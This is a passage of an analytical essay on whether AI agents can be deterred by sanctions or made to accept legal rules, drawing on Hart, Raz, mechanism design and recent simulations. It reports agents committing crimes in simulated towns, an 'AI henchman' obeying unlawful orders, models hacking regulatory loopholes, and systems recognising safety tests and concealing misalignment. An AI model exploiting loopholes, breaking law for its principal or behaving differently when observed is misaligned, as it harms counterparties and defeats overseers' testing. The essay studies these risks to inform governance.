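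| Five runs of each | All crimes | Crimes by the other nine agents | Crimes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 |
| Sanctions, proof from the record | 260 | 9 | 11 |
| Crime tools refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Few victims walked to the police station, so the third study let agents report from anywhere. They then reported about a third of crimes. With the record, 92% of reports were proved and agents committed 118 crimes, compared with 42% and 154 crimes without it. Across both conditions, Anchor still committed 233 of the 272 crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Only eight sanctions were followed by no further crime from the sanctioned agent, and seven of those came in the last two hours of a run. Offenders also committed 32 crimes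 against agents that had reported them.

Anchor's profile instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations, and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that a language-model agent acts from its prompt and profile, so a sanction that doesn't change those may not change its behaviour.

Another possible explanation is that crime was profitable. Intimidation earned 80 Influence, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the researchers estimated the expected loss at about 69 with proof from the record and 34 without it. This did not meet Becker's condition for deterrence, so a perfectly calculating criminal would also have carried on. By the same arithmetic, the penalty would have had to exceed about 240 with the record and 500 without it to deter crime.

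Anchor's reasoning favours the researchers' explanation, as does a variation of the second study in which Influence had no effect on anything. In that variation, crime fell in three of six pairs of runs and rose in the other three. If Anchor did not care about Influence, a larger fine in Influence would probably have achieved little. Arbel and colleagues likewise expect a sanction to work only if, on balance, it hinders the agent's goal.

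The results for the other nine agents give some reason to think threats can work. Their crimes fell from 39 to 18 and then 9 in the second study, and in the third they committed 28 crimes without the record and 11 with it. But agents in the version with the record also read in their prompts that a reported crime "is always proven", so the statement may have had as much effect as the proof. Each version had only five short runs, with one model and one main offender, so the idea still needs testing elsewhere.

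The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation host the platform. There were no crimes while the host was honest. The researchers then programmed it to exempt its own agents, delete evidence against them and file false reports. Anchor, one of the host's agents, committed 71 crimes, and none of the 42 complaints against it succeeded. The host also had innocent agents sanctioned 55 times. These abuses failed when every organisation checked a shared record for itself. The agents did little to adapt to the cheating. Those in the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, though none had succeeded, and nobody proposed expelling any of the host's agents. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol for the shared record, and all three designed the system of rules that runs on it, so it would help if other researchers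 repeated the comparison.

### Deterring a character

Deterrence looked much stronger when models played ordinary people. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) created 10,000 characters with ages, incomes, education and other traits drawn from national statistics. Each faced a single decision, such as whether to shoplift from a luxury store or attack someone with a bottle in a bar, with two legal options and one illegal one. The researchers varied the punishment that the characters expected over six levels. In the results for one developed country, crime rose sharply when the characters believed that offenders rarely got into trouble. From the fourth level up, where serious consequences were likely, none of them chose the crime.

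Nobody in this experiment was punished, and nobody had to decide again afterwards. The result measures how Qwen2.5 portrayed such a person's reaction to a warning. Real people still commit crimes that carry long prison sentences, so a rate of exactly zero suggests that the model reproduced a stereotype of a cautious person. This is consistent with Anchor's behaviour, because in both cases the model played the character it had been given. The effect of an operator's warnings therefore depends on a character that somebody else wrote.

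In a second simulation by Wang and colleagues, a company agent behaved more like Holmes's bad man. It tried to maximise its profit from three workers over four simulated months, while a legislature made new laws in response to the workers' lawsuits. When the law closed a loophole or raised a fine, the company recalculated and switched to a form of exploitation that no rule yet covered, so the penalties changed its conduct without making it treat the workers fairly.

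The workers' incentives mattered too. Their average welfare score was 69.6 when going to court counted as absence from work and 74.7 when it did not, though scores varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that a lawsuit was hardly worth losing a day's pay if the company might only have to return the wages it had withheld. A penalty limited to returning those wages also fails Becker's condition for deterrence.

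### Reasons for doubt and for hope

Kolt lists sanctions that an enforcer might apply to AI agents, including disabling or deregistering them, confiscating their assets and modifying or destroying them. Kolt sees three obstacles:

- Developers and users may refuse to build in sanctions that could cost them business.
- People may be unable to disable agents that are more capable than they are.
- The threat may not deter, because an agent's motives may differ in content and structure from those of people and companies.

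A market operator can get around much of the reluctance without the developer's help, by requiring entrants to post a deposit and accept that their accounts can be suspended. The difficulty of disabling very capable agents is more serious, but it mostly concerns agents outside a market, since a market's server can ignore an agent without switching it off. The doubt about motives is the hardest to dismiss. Anchor's motives were at least written in plain English in its profile. Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's goals to its training data, two kinds of reward in training, the developer's and user's prompts, and its surroundings, and nobody can infer those goals from any one of these alone.

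Kolt describes three earlier works as more optimistic about designing AI systems on Holmes's model: Bryan Casey's *Amoral Machines* (2017), Mark Lemley and Casey's *Remedies for Robots* (2019), and Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor's article on "hard AI crime" (2024). The model is attractive because a designer can enter the expected fine directly into a planning program's calculation of costs, whereas people misjudge risks, lose their tempers and don't know the law. If the fine is large enough and the program estimates the risk correctly, it will comply.

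This suits a delivery robot that minimises an explicit cost better than a language model, which has no such cost written into its code. It also turns every fine into a price. Lemley and Casey's optimism is qualified too, since Kolt cites a later part of their article to support the doubt about motives.

### Whether the agent or its principal is bound

If sanctions on agents are so uncertain, the simplest solution is to have norms bind only the principals, as Noriega and colleagues do for commerce. This fits existing law. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be legal agents under common law, although a human employee or broker can.

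Arbel and colleagues think this leaves too much uncovered. A principal may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. More importantly, even a careful principal may be unable to foresee or monitor an agent's decisions. They imagine a legal system in which only Walmart could be liable when one of its employees went on a murderous rampage. The employee knew about the plan and could have prevented the killings simply by not carrying it out. But the comparison depends on the assumption that liability would influence the agent. For an agent like Anchor, liability might add nothing to what the operator could achieve by blocking its tools.

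O'Keefe et al. propose that the law should treat AI agents as "legal actors", which can act and have duties but need not have rights. Legal persons have both, though not always to the same degree. The law protects young children, for instance, while imposing fewer duties on them than on adults. The proposal reverses that arrangement, and O'Keefe et al. acknowledge that the troubling historical precedent is slavery, which they reject as a model. They answer the objection that an agent is only a tool by imagining a knife that could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade. It would be reasonable to require that knife to do so, even though nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing.

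Many legal duties also depend on a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive. O'Keefe et al. suggest that courts could infer an agent's state of mind from its instructions, written reasoning and behaviour, as they already infer people's from observable evidence. Lawmakers could also define offences for agents by the act alone, so that a false statement made to obtain money would be a violation whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

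Giving AI agents legal duties is useful partly because it makes it easier to hold their principals liable. O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if that conduct was a legal wrong, and an agent without duties cannot commit one. A court could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. O'Keefe considers this test workable for today's agents but expects it to fail for an agent that negotiates with hundreds of people at once or erases its own memory. The test also cannot work for a law that applies only to AI, because a human could not break that law.

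*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) objects that giving agents responsibility for crimes is impractical because nobody can punish them as they would a human. Under Austin's theory this objection would succeed, because a duty exists only if there is a sanction for breaking it. But O'Keefe et al. do not rely on punishing the agent. They want the law to require developers and users to make sure that agents are designed to obey it, so the agent's duty sets the standard and developers and users are responsible for seeing that it is met. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) questions how far design can ensure obedience, because a trained model's behaviour does not reduce to fixed rules as that of conventional code does. This makes obedience harder to guarantee, but a court could still judge whether an agent had disobeyed the law.

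### Copies, new names and several principals

Suppose a company runs 20 copies of a buying agent, and one of them makes a false complaint to get a refund. If only the company is bound, nobody has to find out which copy lied, but if the agent is bound, someone has to decide what counts as "the agent". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that punishing the underlying model would affect innocent copies. Punishing one account would leave the company free to open another.

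Arbel and colleagues explain the choice with identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either succeeds, Anna will even confess to Betty's offences, and the law has to punish both. So the law should draw an agent's boundaries around its goals. The 20 copies all want to cut the same company's costs, so they count as one agent, and suspending only the liar would leave 19 others to pursue the same goal. Treating the copies as one agent has much the same practical effect as binding the company.

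Copies of a model can also have different goals. All ten agents in the simulated town ran on the same model, so punishing it would have affected the nine that rarely offended. Rewriting Anchor's profile would have been more targeted, but only whoever controlled the profile could have done so.

An agent that changes its name is a problem for both views. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares a sanctioned agent that clones itself and obtains new credentials to a "phoenix company", which people set up to escape an old company's liabilities. If the operator has verified the company behind each account, it can refuse the new account. If it knows only account names, it can neither fine the principal nor recognise the agent. Requiring a fresh €50 deposit for every account at least makes each new name cost money, even if the operator can't tell who or what has returned.

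The hardest case is an action to which several parties contributed. In a story set in 2030, Arbel and colleagues imagine a man who lets an assistant improve his internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, sends out cheap open-source agents and takes data from a mapping service. His network ends up using a defence contractor's access point without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. The man and the companies can each blame someone else's software, and perhaps none of them was careless. If agents had legal duties, a court could find that the connection was a wrong even if no human had committed one, but those duties would not help it identify whose agent was responsible.

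Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company owned by identifiable people and run by AI agents. It could hold property and be sued, and its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate. The certificate would link each action to an owner and a pool of assets. The agents would have reason to protect those assets, because they need money and computing power for almost any goal. Companies whose agents squandered their assets would go out of business. This would stop even agents that fines don't deter, because they could no longer pay for computing.

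The certificate works best for actions that need legal or technical recognition, such as signing a contract or paying a bill. In the air-filter market, software could reject any offer without a certificate. But an agent can join a badly protected wireless network without one, so Arbel and colleagues also consider legal requirements at points agents cannot easily avoid, such as access to computing power.

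## Compliance: matching a rule and following it

Three buyers in the air-filter market pay for their orders within the 48-hour deadline. The first makes all its payments at the end of each day and has never read the deadline. The second has calculated that the 5% surcharge for paying late would cost more than it could earn in interest by waiting. The third pays because payment is due. All three conform to the rule, meaning that their behaviour matches it, and the operator's records show no difference between them. The second buyer obeys out of self-interest and would pay late if the surcharge fell far enough. Only the third accepts the rule, in that it treats the deadline itself as a reason to pay.

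### Being obliged and having an obligation

Hart explained the difference between obedience and acceptance with a robbery. In *The Concept of Law*, a gunman orders someone to hand over money and threatens to shoot. The victim who pays was obliged to pay, but had no obligation to. Saying that people were obliged to do something usually describes their beliefs and motives, namely that they expected harm if they refused and acted to avoid it. An obligation exists whatever the person believes or fears. For example, a man who ignores his military call-up and bribes the police still has an obligation to report, even if he has no chance of being punished. If having an obligation simply meant being likely to be punished, it would be contradictory to say that he has one.

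The robbery lacks a rule that people use as a standard. Hart illustrated such a rule with a traffic light. An observer who watches a junction for long enough can predict that cars will stop at a red light, much as one predicts rain from dark clouds. The drivers take the internal point of view. They treat the red light as a signal to stop and a reason to criticise anyone who doesn't, themselves included.

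A language model starts out much like the observer, because developers first train it to predict text, including text about what people do at red lights. It can learn to describe perfectly how a law-abiding buyer behaves without being disposed to behave that way itself. Later training is supposed to give it that disposition.

Acceptance does not require moral approval. Hart thought that people might accept a rule out of long-term self-interest, concern for others, tradition or a wish to do as others do. This makes acceptance easier to attribute to software, but it also narrows the gap between the buyer that accepts the deadline and the one that calculates whether to meet it. The two still differ in when they consider their own interest. A buyer may accept the market's rules because membership benefits it in the long run, and then pay on time without working out whether that particular payment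 is worth making.

Hart asked for less than Kolt, who describes the internal point of view as the attitude of subjects in a well-functioning legal system. For Hart, a legal system needs officials who accept its rules of recognition, change and adjudication as common standards, but everyone else only has to obey most of the time, from any motive. He called a society in which only officials accepted the rules deplorably sheeplike, and warned that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, but he did not deny that it had law. So a market can work with trading agents that care only about surcharges, provided that whoever judges the packaging and collects the money treats the rules as binding.

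### Reasons that exclude other reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar distinction between conforming to a reason, which means doing what it favours, and complying with it, which means doing so for that reason. This use of "comply" is narrower than the everyday one. Raz thought conformity is usually all that matters. A seller has a reason not to ship mouldy filters, and the buyer is no worse off if the seller refrained only because it had no mouldy ones in stock.

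Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) argues that a rule gives people a reason to act and also affects which other reasons they may act on. In one of its examples, Ann hears late at night about an investment offer that expires at midnight. She is tired and has a rule against making important decisions in that state, so she declines without concluding that the investment is bad. Her rule gives her what Raz called an exclusionary reason, which here is a reason not to act on her own assessment of the investment. An order or a law likewise favours an action and excludes some of the reasons against it, such as inconvenience, though not necessarily all of them.

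This differs from giving a rule a very large weight. Suppose the buyer is a hospital, and its agent could treat the payment deadline in three ways:

| How the agent treats the deadline | Paying late saves €10 | Paying late saves €10,000 | The money is needed for oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts a violation as a cost of €50 | Pays on time | Pays late | Depends on the price it puts on oxygen |
| Never pays late | Pays on time | Pays on time | Pays on time |
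| Excludes savings as a reason | Pays on time | Pays on time | Weighs the emergency against the deadline |

An agent that ignores savings when deciding whether to follow a rule will not break the rule for any saving, however large, but it can still respond to an emergency. Deciding which considerations a rule excludes is difficult because its text seldom specifies them.

Raz argued that it can be rational to ignore a good reason, because people often do better by following an authority than by relying on their own judgement, especially when tired, biased or badly informed. This argument is weaker for an agent that calculates better than the market's operator. There is still a case for such an agent to ignore good reasons, because the seller can then count on the payment without guessing what the agent's calculations will show.

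### From recognising a norm to acting on it

In the 1990s the Italian cognitive scientists Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi divided norm-following into steps that a programmer could model. An agent first has to recognise a norm. If a message tells it to pay in advance, for example, it checks whether the sender has the authority to demand this and whether the demand applies to agents like itself. If both are true, it comes to believe that the norm exists. It then decides whether to adopt the norm as a goal. If it does, that goal competes with its other goals, and the agent acts on the norm only if the goal becomes an intention.

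The steps help an operator diagnose a violation. A late buyer may not know about the deadline, may know but reject it, or may intend to pay but have a more urgent use for the money. Publishing the rule more clearly would help only a buyer that does not know about it, and a larger surcharge is more likely to work on a buyer that rejects it.

In a 1998 paper with the computer scientist Frank Dignum, Conte and Castelfranchi argued that an autonomous agent accepts a norm only if it sees doing so as a way to achieve one of its own goals. If that goal is to avoid a surcharge, the agent obeys out of self-interest. But the goal could also be to respect legitimate norms in general, which is closer to what Hart meant by acceptance.

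The BOID architecture, which Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani and colleagues presented in 2001, deals with competition between goals. Its name stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, each of which consists of if-then rules. Suppose an agent intends to go to a conference, wants a room near the venue, is obliged to book a cheap room, and believes that there are no cheap rooms nearby. The program applies one rule at a time, in a fixed order of priority, and skips any rule that contradicts an earlier conclusion. An agent that puts desires before obligations is "selfish" and books an expensive room near the venue, while one that puts obligations first is "social" and takes a cheap room further away.

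In a social agent of this kind, even the strongest desire cannot outweigh an obligation, which resembles Raz's exclusion more than a large weight does. But the designer chose to rank obligations above desires. The basic design also gives the agent no way to criticise other agents for booking expensive rooms, so it has only part of the internal point of view.

Another approach changes which plans the agent can choose. A BDI agent, named after beliefs, desires and intentions, chooses from a library of plans. In 2009 Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck showed how such an agent could edit its library when it accepts a norm. The agent adds a plan to fulfil an obligation, and suppresses plans that would violate a prohibition until the prohibition expires. This is reliable, but the agent can't use a suppressed plan even in an emergency.

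A language-model agent has no separate components for these steps, because one network processes norms, instructions and offers together. A developer can ask the model to write down which norms apply before it acts, but the norms it lists may not determine its action.

### Compliant runs

Logicians usually define compliance without mentioning an agent's reasons. They define a run as one path through a diagram of states and actions, like the one for the railway:

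*s*₀ → *s*₁ → *s*₂ → …

In the simplest case, a norm marks some steps as forbidden, and a run is compliant if it contains none of them.

Deadlines complicate this, because whether doing nothing is a violation depends on what happened earlier. The state must therefore include a clock. If a buyer accepts an offer at time *t*, the run complies with the payment rule only if the buyer pays at some time *t*′ with *t* ≤ *t*′ ≤ *t* + 48 hours. Before the deadline, an observer may have to answer "not yet known".

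A single verdict also loses information when one duty applies only if another is violated. Guido Governatori and colleagues, working on business contracts, therefore distinguished ideal from sub-ideal behaviour. Suppose a buyer must pay €400 by Wednesday or, failing that, €420 on Thursday. Paying €400 by Wednesday is ideal. Paying €420 on Thursday is sub-ideal, because the buyer violates the first duty but fulfils the one that repairs the violation. Never paying is neither ideal nor sub-ideal.

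All of these definitions describe conformity. A buyer that pays the surcharge out of habit, one that pays out of calculation and one that pays because it accepts the rule can all produce the same run, and so can a train with locked brakes. Telling them apart requires comparing runs with different starting conditions, such as one in which the surcharge has been abolished.

### Whether an optimiser can respond to a norm

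Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained on human feedback can never be governed by norms, whatever their behaviour looks like. The argument has five premises:

1. A system governed by norms must be able to treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere can justify crossing them.
2. It must also be able to stop when a boundary is threatened, through an alarm that stands outside its ordinary reasoning.
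3. In an optimising system, the maximisation of an objective determines every internal step and every output.
4. Such a system measures all values on one scale, where each can be traded for the others, and always pursues the highest score, so it has neither absolute boundaries nor a real ability to stop.
5. Training on human feedback turns a language model into an optimising system of this kind.

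Sarma supports the second premise with a regress argument. A faulty reasoner cannot be trusted to work out that it is faulty, and a second reasoner checking it would need a third to check the second. Pain avoids this problem because it makes people pull a hand off a hot stove without deliberating. For the fourth premise, Sarma imagines a system that gets 100 points for accuracy. It would give up accuracy if pleasing the user instead earned 101 points.

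The fifth premise is the most doubtful. Developers use the reward to adjust a model's weights during training. When the model is in use, it normally calculates probabilities for the next piece of text, and no reward is involved. The AI researcher Alex Turner made a similar point in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Sarma uses the same distinction to exempt people from the argument, because evolution selected for reproductive fitness but produced creatures that act on internal mechanisms instead of calculating fitness. Training may likewise have produced mechanisms that do not calculate reward. Sarma replies that any disposition produced this way is by definition a weighted part of the reward, but this describes where the disposition came from and leaves open how it works.

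The fourth premise does not hold for every objective either. If accuracy earns 100 points and pleasing the user earns at most 50, the system never gains by giving up accuracy to please the user. A designer could also rank the aims, so that the system considers profit only among options that satisfy the rule. Sarma objects that a ranked system must have some threshold at which it stops pursuing the first aim, and that this threshold shows that the aim can be traded off. That may be true of accuracy, which comes in degrees, but a rule that a buyer must pay by Wednesday at 11:00 needs no such threshold, because the buyer either has paid by then or has not.

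It also matters what counts as the system. Sarma regards a safety filter as external management of an instrument, because the optimiser itself recognises no boundary. But a purchasing agent may consist of a model, a memory and a payment tool with its own limit, and treating only the model as the agent is a choice. Sarma accepts that for systems with both optimising and non-optimising parts, the question is empirical and depends on the particular design.

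Sarma holds that a person who gives in to pressure has violated a norm but still has the capacity to follow it, whereas a model that flatters its user shows that it never had that capacity. The two failures are similar, and behaviour alone cannot justify treating them differently, so the distinction depends on the disputed account of how models work. Sarma's first premise is also stricter than Hart's account, which allows people to accept rules for reasons of long-term interest.

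Even if the proof fails, Sarma's warning about trained refusals is sound. Users can often find a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets a model to do something it normally refuses, so a refusal that held in every test may still fail. Sarma wants people to check every consequential output, but fears that reviewers with quotas to meet will only check whether it looks right. On Hart's account this would be especially damaging, because reviewers act as the system's officials, and the system requires its officials to accept its rules.

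### The case for law-following AI

O'Keefe et al. want AI agents to behave like someone who regards the law as imposing obligations, whatever mental states the agents have or lack. This avoids the dispute about what happens inside a model. Such an agent refuses to break the law for its principal even when nobody would find out. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, use the term "law-following AI" for three closely related concepts, starting with the technology itself. In the 2025 article, the term also refers to the policy of requiring that technology.

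An AI henchman, by contrast, breaks the law when that is advantageous, but it may still have an excellent compliance record. O'Keefe et al. compare it to a drug smuggler who obeys traffic laws because being stopped for speeding could expose the drugs. Years of conformity to minor rules would therefore be weak evidence of what the agent would do when a serious violation was worth the risk.

The argument in "Law-Following AI" is most persuasive when applied to agents that governments use. The paper describes a president who orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election opponent. Human soldiers have a duty to disobey some unlawful orders, may face prosecution themselves, and may simply refuse. An AI henchman, loyal to the president rather than the law, would refuse mainly because of the risk to the president, and legal immunity might remove that risk. Fear of punishment would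 then no longer make the agent obey the law, because neither it nor the president would have anything to fear. A would-be dictator today needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, and AI henchmen could replace many of them.

The law already expects something similar of people who act for organisations. Company directors who intentionally make their company break the law violate their duty of good faith. *The Law-Following AI Framework* says that the proposal builds on ordinary agency law, which assumes that agents must still follow the law themselves, so that principals cannot profit by passing harm on to others.

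O'Keefe et al. give priority to basic criminal, constitutional and tort law rather than insisting on perfect obedience to every law. They allow that an agent might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal. They suggest that anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes setting, such as government, should first have to show that it follows the law.

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue that developers could draw on law in three ways. They could use its content as a target, its methods of interpretation for vague instructions such as "respect privacy", and its institutions, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty, as models for design. Much of their case rests on legitimacy, since democratic law comes from public procedures that allow people to object, while companies write most of the rules that now guide AI systems.

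They treat legality as a lower bound, since much harmful conduct is legal. They also recognise that an agent can be too obedient. The law excuses some violations, for example in emergencies, and civil disobedience has sometimes been justified. It is also unclear whose law applies if the developer, the server, the user and the person affected are in four different countries. An agent that followed the strictest law might be useless, and one that could choose would have an incentive to pick the most lenient.

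### Maximum profit, legally

The security researcher Bruce Schneier proposed a hard case for these ideas in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). Suppose someone gives an AI system the world's financial information and all its laws and regulations, and tells it to pursue "maximum profit legally". Schneier expected it to find many new ways of exploiting the rules, including some that people would never notice.

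The agent could treat the word "legally" as a cost, subtracting expected fines from expected profits, which would make it a henchman. Or it could treat the word as a filter, removing illegal plans before it compares profits. With a perfect filter, the agent would never break the law, even unobserved, and so would satisfy the basic demand of O'Keefe et al. But it would still search the remaining plans for gaps in the rules.

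Suppose the air-filter market lets buyers cancel unpaid orders free of charge. An agent accepts an offer, cancels after 47 hours and accepts again, repeating this for weeks to hold the price without paying. When filters become cheaper elsewhere, it cancels for good. The seller has lost other customers, but the agent has broken no rule, so a larger surcharge would not deter it.

Kolt concludes that sanctions will fail against Schneier's agent, and suggests that an agent with an internal point of view might respect the spirit of the law as well as the letter. Accepting a rule does not guarantee this. It means treating the rule as a reason, which does not settle how to interpret it. A taxpayer can fully accept the tax code as binding and still claim every deduction it allows. The agent would also need a method of interpretation that considers purpose, such as asking why the market allows free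 cancellation. If the purpose is to let buyers correct mistakes, cancelling every two days to hold a price defeats it.

This puts the agent in a difficult position, because its principal asked for maximum profit and a loophole is legal until someone closes it. Legislators can help by making purpose part of the law. Some countries have general anti-avoidance rules that deny tax advantages to artificial arrangements, so an agent that filtered out illegal plans would also have to consider purpose. However, such rules make it less certain what is legal, which leaves the agent with more legal risk to judge.

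Schneier's prediction now has experimental support. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes training models by reinforcement learning in 32 environments based on real systems of rules. The models were rewarded only for scoring well and were not asked to find loopholes, but they found some that institutions had previously needed formal action or amended regulations to close. One environment corresponded to real "pay-for-delay" deals, in which a drug company pays a competitor to postpone a cheaper version of its medicine. The US Supreme Court opened such deals to antitrust scrutiny in 2013.

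When asked to critique themselves, the models flagged only 37% of the loopholes, with large differences between subjects. The repairs they proposed often corrected the reported score but left the underlying weakness in place. Kolt and colleagues consider it an advantage that existing procedures update the law, so an agent aligned with the law gets a new target whenever it changes. But legislators have to notice a loophole first, and Schneier doubted that they could keep up with hundreds or thousands of new ones.

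### Telling acceptance from conformity

Since a single run cannot reveal an agent's reasons, a tester has to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes too. Four changes are especially useful in the air-filter market:

| Change | Agent that weighs penalties | Agent with a fixed habit | Agent that accepts the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surcharge ends, but the duty to pay on time remains | Pays late if this saves money | Pays on time | Pays on time |
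| Nobody appears to be keeping records | Pays late if this saves money | Pays on time | Pays on time |
| The payment service fails just before the deadline | Does whatever is cheapest | Repeats the failed payment | Looks for another way to pay, or tells the seller |
| Free cancellation makes it possible to hold a price | Uses the loophole if it pays | Probably ignores it | Depends on how it interprets the rule |

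No single test in the table is enough to show why an agent complies. Removing sanctions and observers exposes an agent that calculates whether to comply, but does not distinguish acceptance from habit. New cases distinguish them better, because an agent that uses the deadline as a standard has to work out what it requires when the usual procedure fails. The loophole case tests how the agent interprets the rule as much as whether it accepts it. Hart's definition suggests also testing whether the agent applies the rule to itself by reporting its own late payment when this puts it at a disadvantage. Reports about others are weaker evidence, because an agent may gain from a rival's punishment.

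The tester could also ask the agent for its reasons or read its written reasoning. But a model can learn to give the reasons a conscientious buyer would give, and Kolt and colleagues warn that such reasoning often doesn't reliably show why a system produced an output.

All these tests assume that the agent does not know it is being tested. Schneier gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect official emissions tests and switch on their pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The engineers intended to cheat, but Schneier pointed out that an AI system might arrive at the same solution because nobody had told it to behave the same way when unobserved. Kolt and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which AI systems recognised that they were undergoing safety tests, and other studies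 in which systems concealed their misalignment.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a tester thinks an agent is equally likely to accept a rule or to be pretending. An agent that accepts the rule always passes, while a pretender passes only if it recognises the test, which happens with probability *r*. After one pass, the probability that the agent accepts the rule is

1 / (1 + *r*)

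If agents that only pretend to follow a rule recognise 10% of tests, a pass raises the tester's confidence that an agent is really following it from 50% to 91%. If they recognise 90%, a pass raises it only to 53%. Twenty passes would then raise it to 89% if recognition were independent across tests, but it rarely is. If pretenders can recognise every test by the same artificial company names, twenty passes provide no more evidence than one.

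Testers can more easily rule out that an agent accepts a rule than establish that it does. An agent that fails a test by paying late when it believes nobody is looking has shown that it does not reliably conform, unless it thought the whole situation was a game.

Scientists at West Virginia University caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, where the software did not detect a test. The equivalent for AI agents is to study their conduct in real use, which Kolt and colleagues recommend alongside experiments. In the air-filter market, real payments are easy to study because the operator records all of them. But those records also let software detect and charge for every late payment, so the operator hardly needs buyers to accept the payment deadline. Acceptance would matter more in a seller's warehouse, where the operator cannot see whether an agent chooses a strong box or a thin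 one.

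## Economic accounts of institutions: rules of the game or equilibria

An economist studying the seller's warehouse would first ask what the agent gains from using a strong box or a thin one, given what it expects buyers, rivals and the operator to do, rather than whether it accepts the packaging rule. Economists use "institution" for the lasting arrangements that shape these expectations, such as money, property and the rules of a market, but they disagree about what an institution consists of. Some define it as a set of rules that determine the game participants play, while others define it as an equilibrium of a game, which is a pattern of behaviour from which no participant gains by departing alone.

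### Rules that define the game

The economic historian Douglass North gave the best-known statement of the rules view in 1990, when he called institutions "the rules of the game in a society". He included both formal rules, such as constitutions and statutes, and informal ones, such as conventions and codes of conduct (Greif and Kingston, *Institutions*, 2011). Elinor Ostrom arranged rules in levels. Operational rules govern daily dealings, collective-choice rules govern how people change the operational rules, and constitutional rules govern how they change the collective-choice rules. A change needs the support of a "minimum coalition", which might be a majority of voters in a democracy, the dictator alone in a dictatorship, or just the operator in the air-filter market.

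This approach helps explain why bad rules survive. Suppose a new fee schedule would benefit the sellers by more than it cost the operator. The sellers could promise to compensate the operator, but if nobody can make them pay after the schedule changes, the operator has a reason to block the change. Greif and Kingston take this point about commitment from the economist Daron Acemoglu.

In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) used the word "game" in its game-theoretic sense. A mechanism, or game form, consists of each participant's available strategies and an outcome function, which assigns a physical result to every combination of strategies. Adding the participants' preferences turns the game form into a game. In an election, for example, the outcome is who wins, and the payoffs reflect how much each person likes that result. A designer can change the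 strategies and the outcome function, but can influence the payoffs only through them.

An outcome function represents legal powers quite well, because it can make a late "accept" message ineffective without forbidding it.

Mechanism design is the search for a game form in which self-interested participants produce the result the designer wants. Suppose a buyer's agent values a batch of filters at €450, and the market sells it by sealed bids. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding its true value of €450 is a dominant strategy for the agent, meaning that it is at least as good as any other strategy, whatever the other bidders do. If the highest rival bid is €400, the agent wins the batch for €400, whereas a bid of €390 would lose it. If the highest rival bid is €470, the agent could win by bidding €480, but it would pay €20 more than the batch is worth to it.

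Honesty is harder to get when participants share what they pay for. Suppose the sellers jointly fund a packaging inspector, and each pays according to how much it claims to value the inspections. Hurwicz recounts Paul Samuelson's objection from the 1950s that participants in such a scheme gain by understating their interest. Samuelson conjectured that any decentralised scheme would have the same problem. In 1977, Theodore Groves and John Ledyard published rules under which each participant submits only a number within certain limits, which need not reveal how much it values the shared good. With three or more participants, the equilibria of their game are efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off.

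### Moves outside the rules

These results assume that participants choose only among the permitted strategies. In practice, the winning bidder might refuse to pay, or the auctioneer might invent a rival bid of €449. Hurwicz uses the term "true game" for the game that includes every feasible strategy, legal or illegal. In an equilibrium of the legal game, no participant gains by switching to another legal strategy, but switching to an illegal one may still be profitable. Hurwicz therefore rejects the common claim that equilibria enforce themselves.

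Hurwicz defines enforcement as successful when the outcomes of the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. A strict version would require every illegal strategy to be worse than some legal one, whatever the other players do. Hurwicz thought a weaker standard more reasonable, because someone who normally obeys the law may gain nothing by obeying it when everyone else is cheating.

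Some work on AI agents aims for the strict version. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) describes Institutional AI, the approach behind the fines in the simulated Cournot market, as building environments in which compliance is each agent's dominant strategy. In *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) want the rules to constrain agents from outside, whatever happens inside them, and to rely only on explicit, verifiable mechanisms, without the informal social pressure that supports human institutions. But many firms in the Cournot market kept colluding despite the fines. Either compliance was not the dominant strategy for those firms, or the models running them did not play it.

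### Two trains as a game

The equilibrium view starts from what participants do and expect. Suppose the two trains reach opposite ends of the tunnel at the same moment. If both enter, they crash and each loses 10. If only one enters, it gains 2, and the other gains 1 because it can follow later. If both wait, neither gains. In each cell, the eastbound train's payoff comes first.

| | Westbound enters | Westbound waits |
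|---|---|---|
| **Eastbound enters** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Eastbound waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

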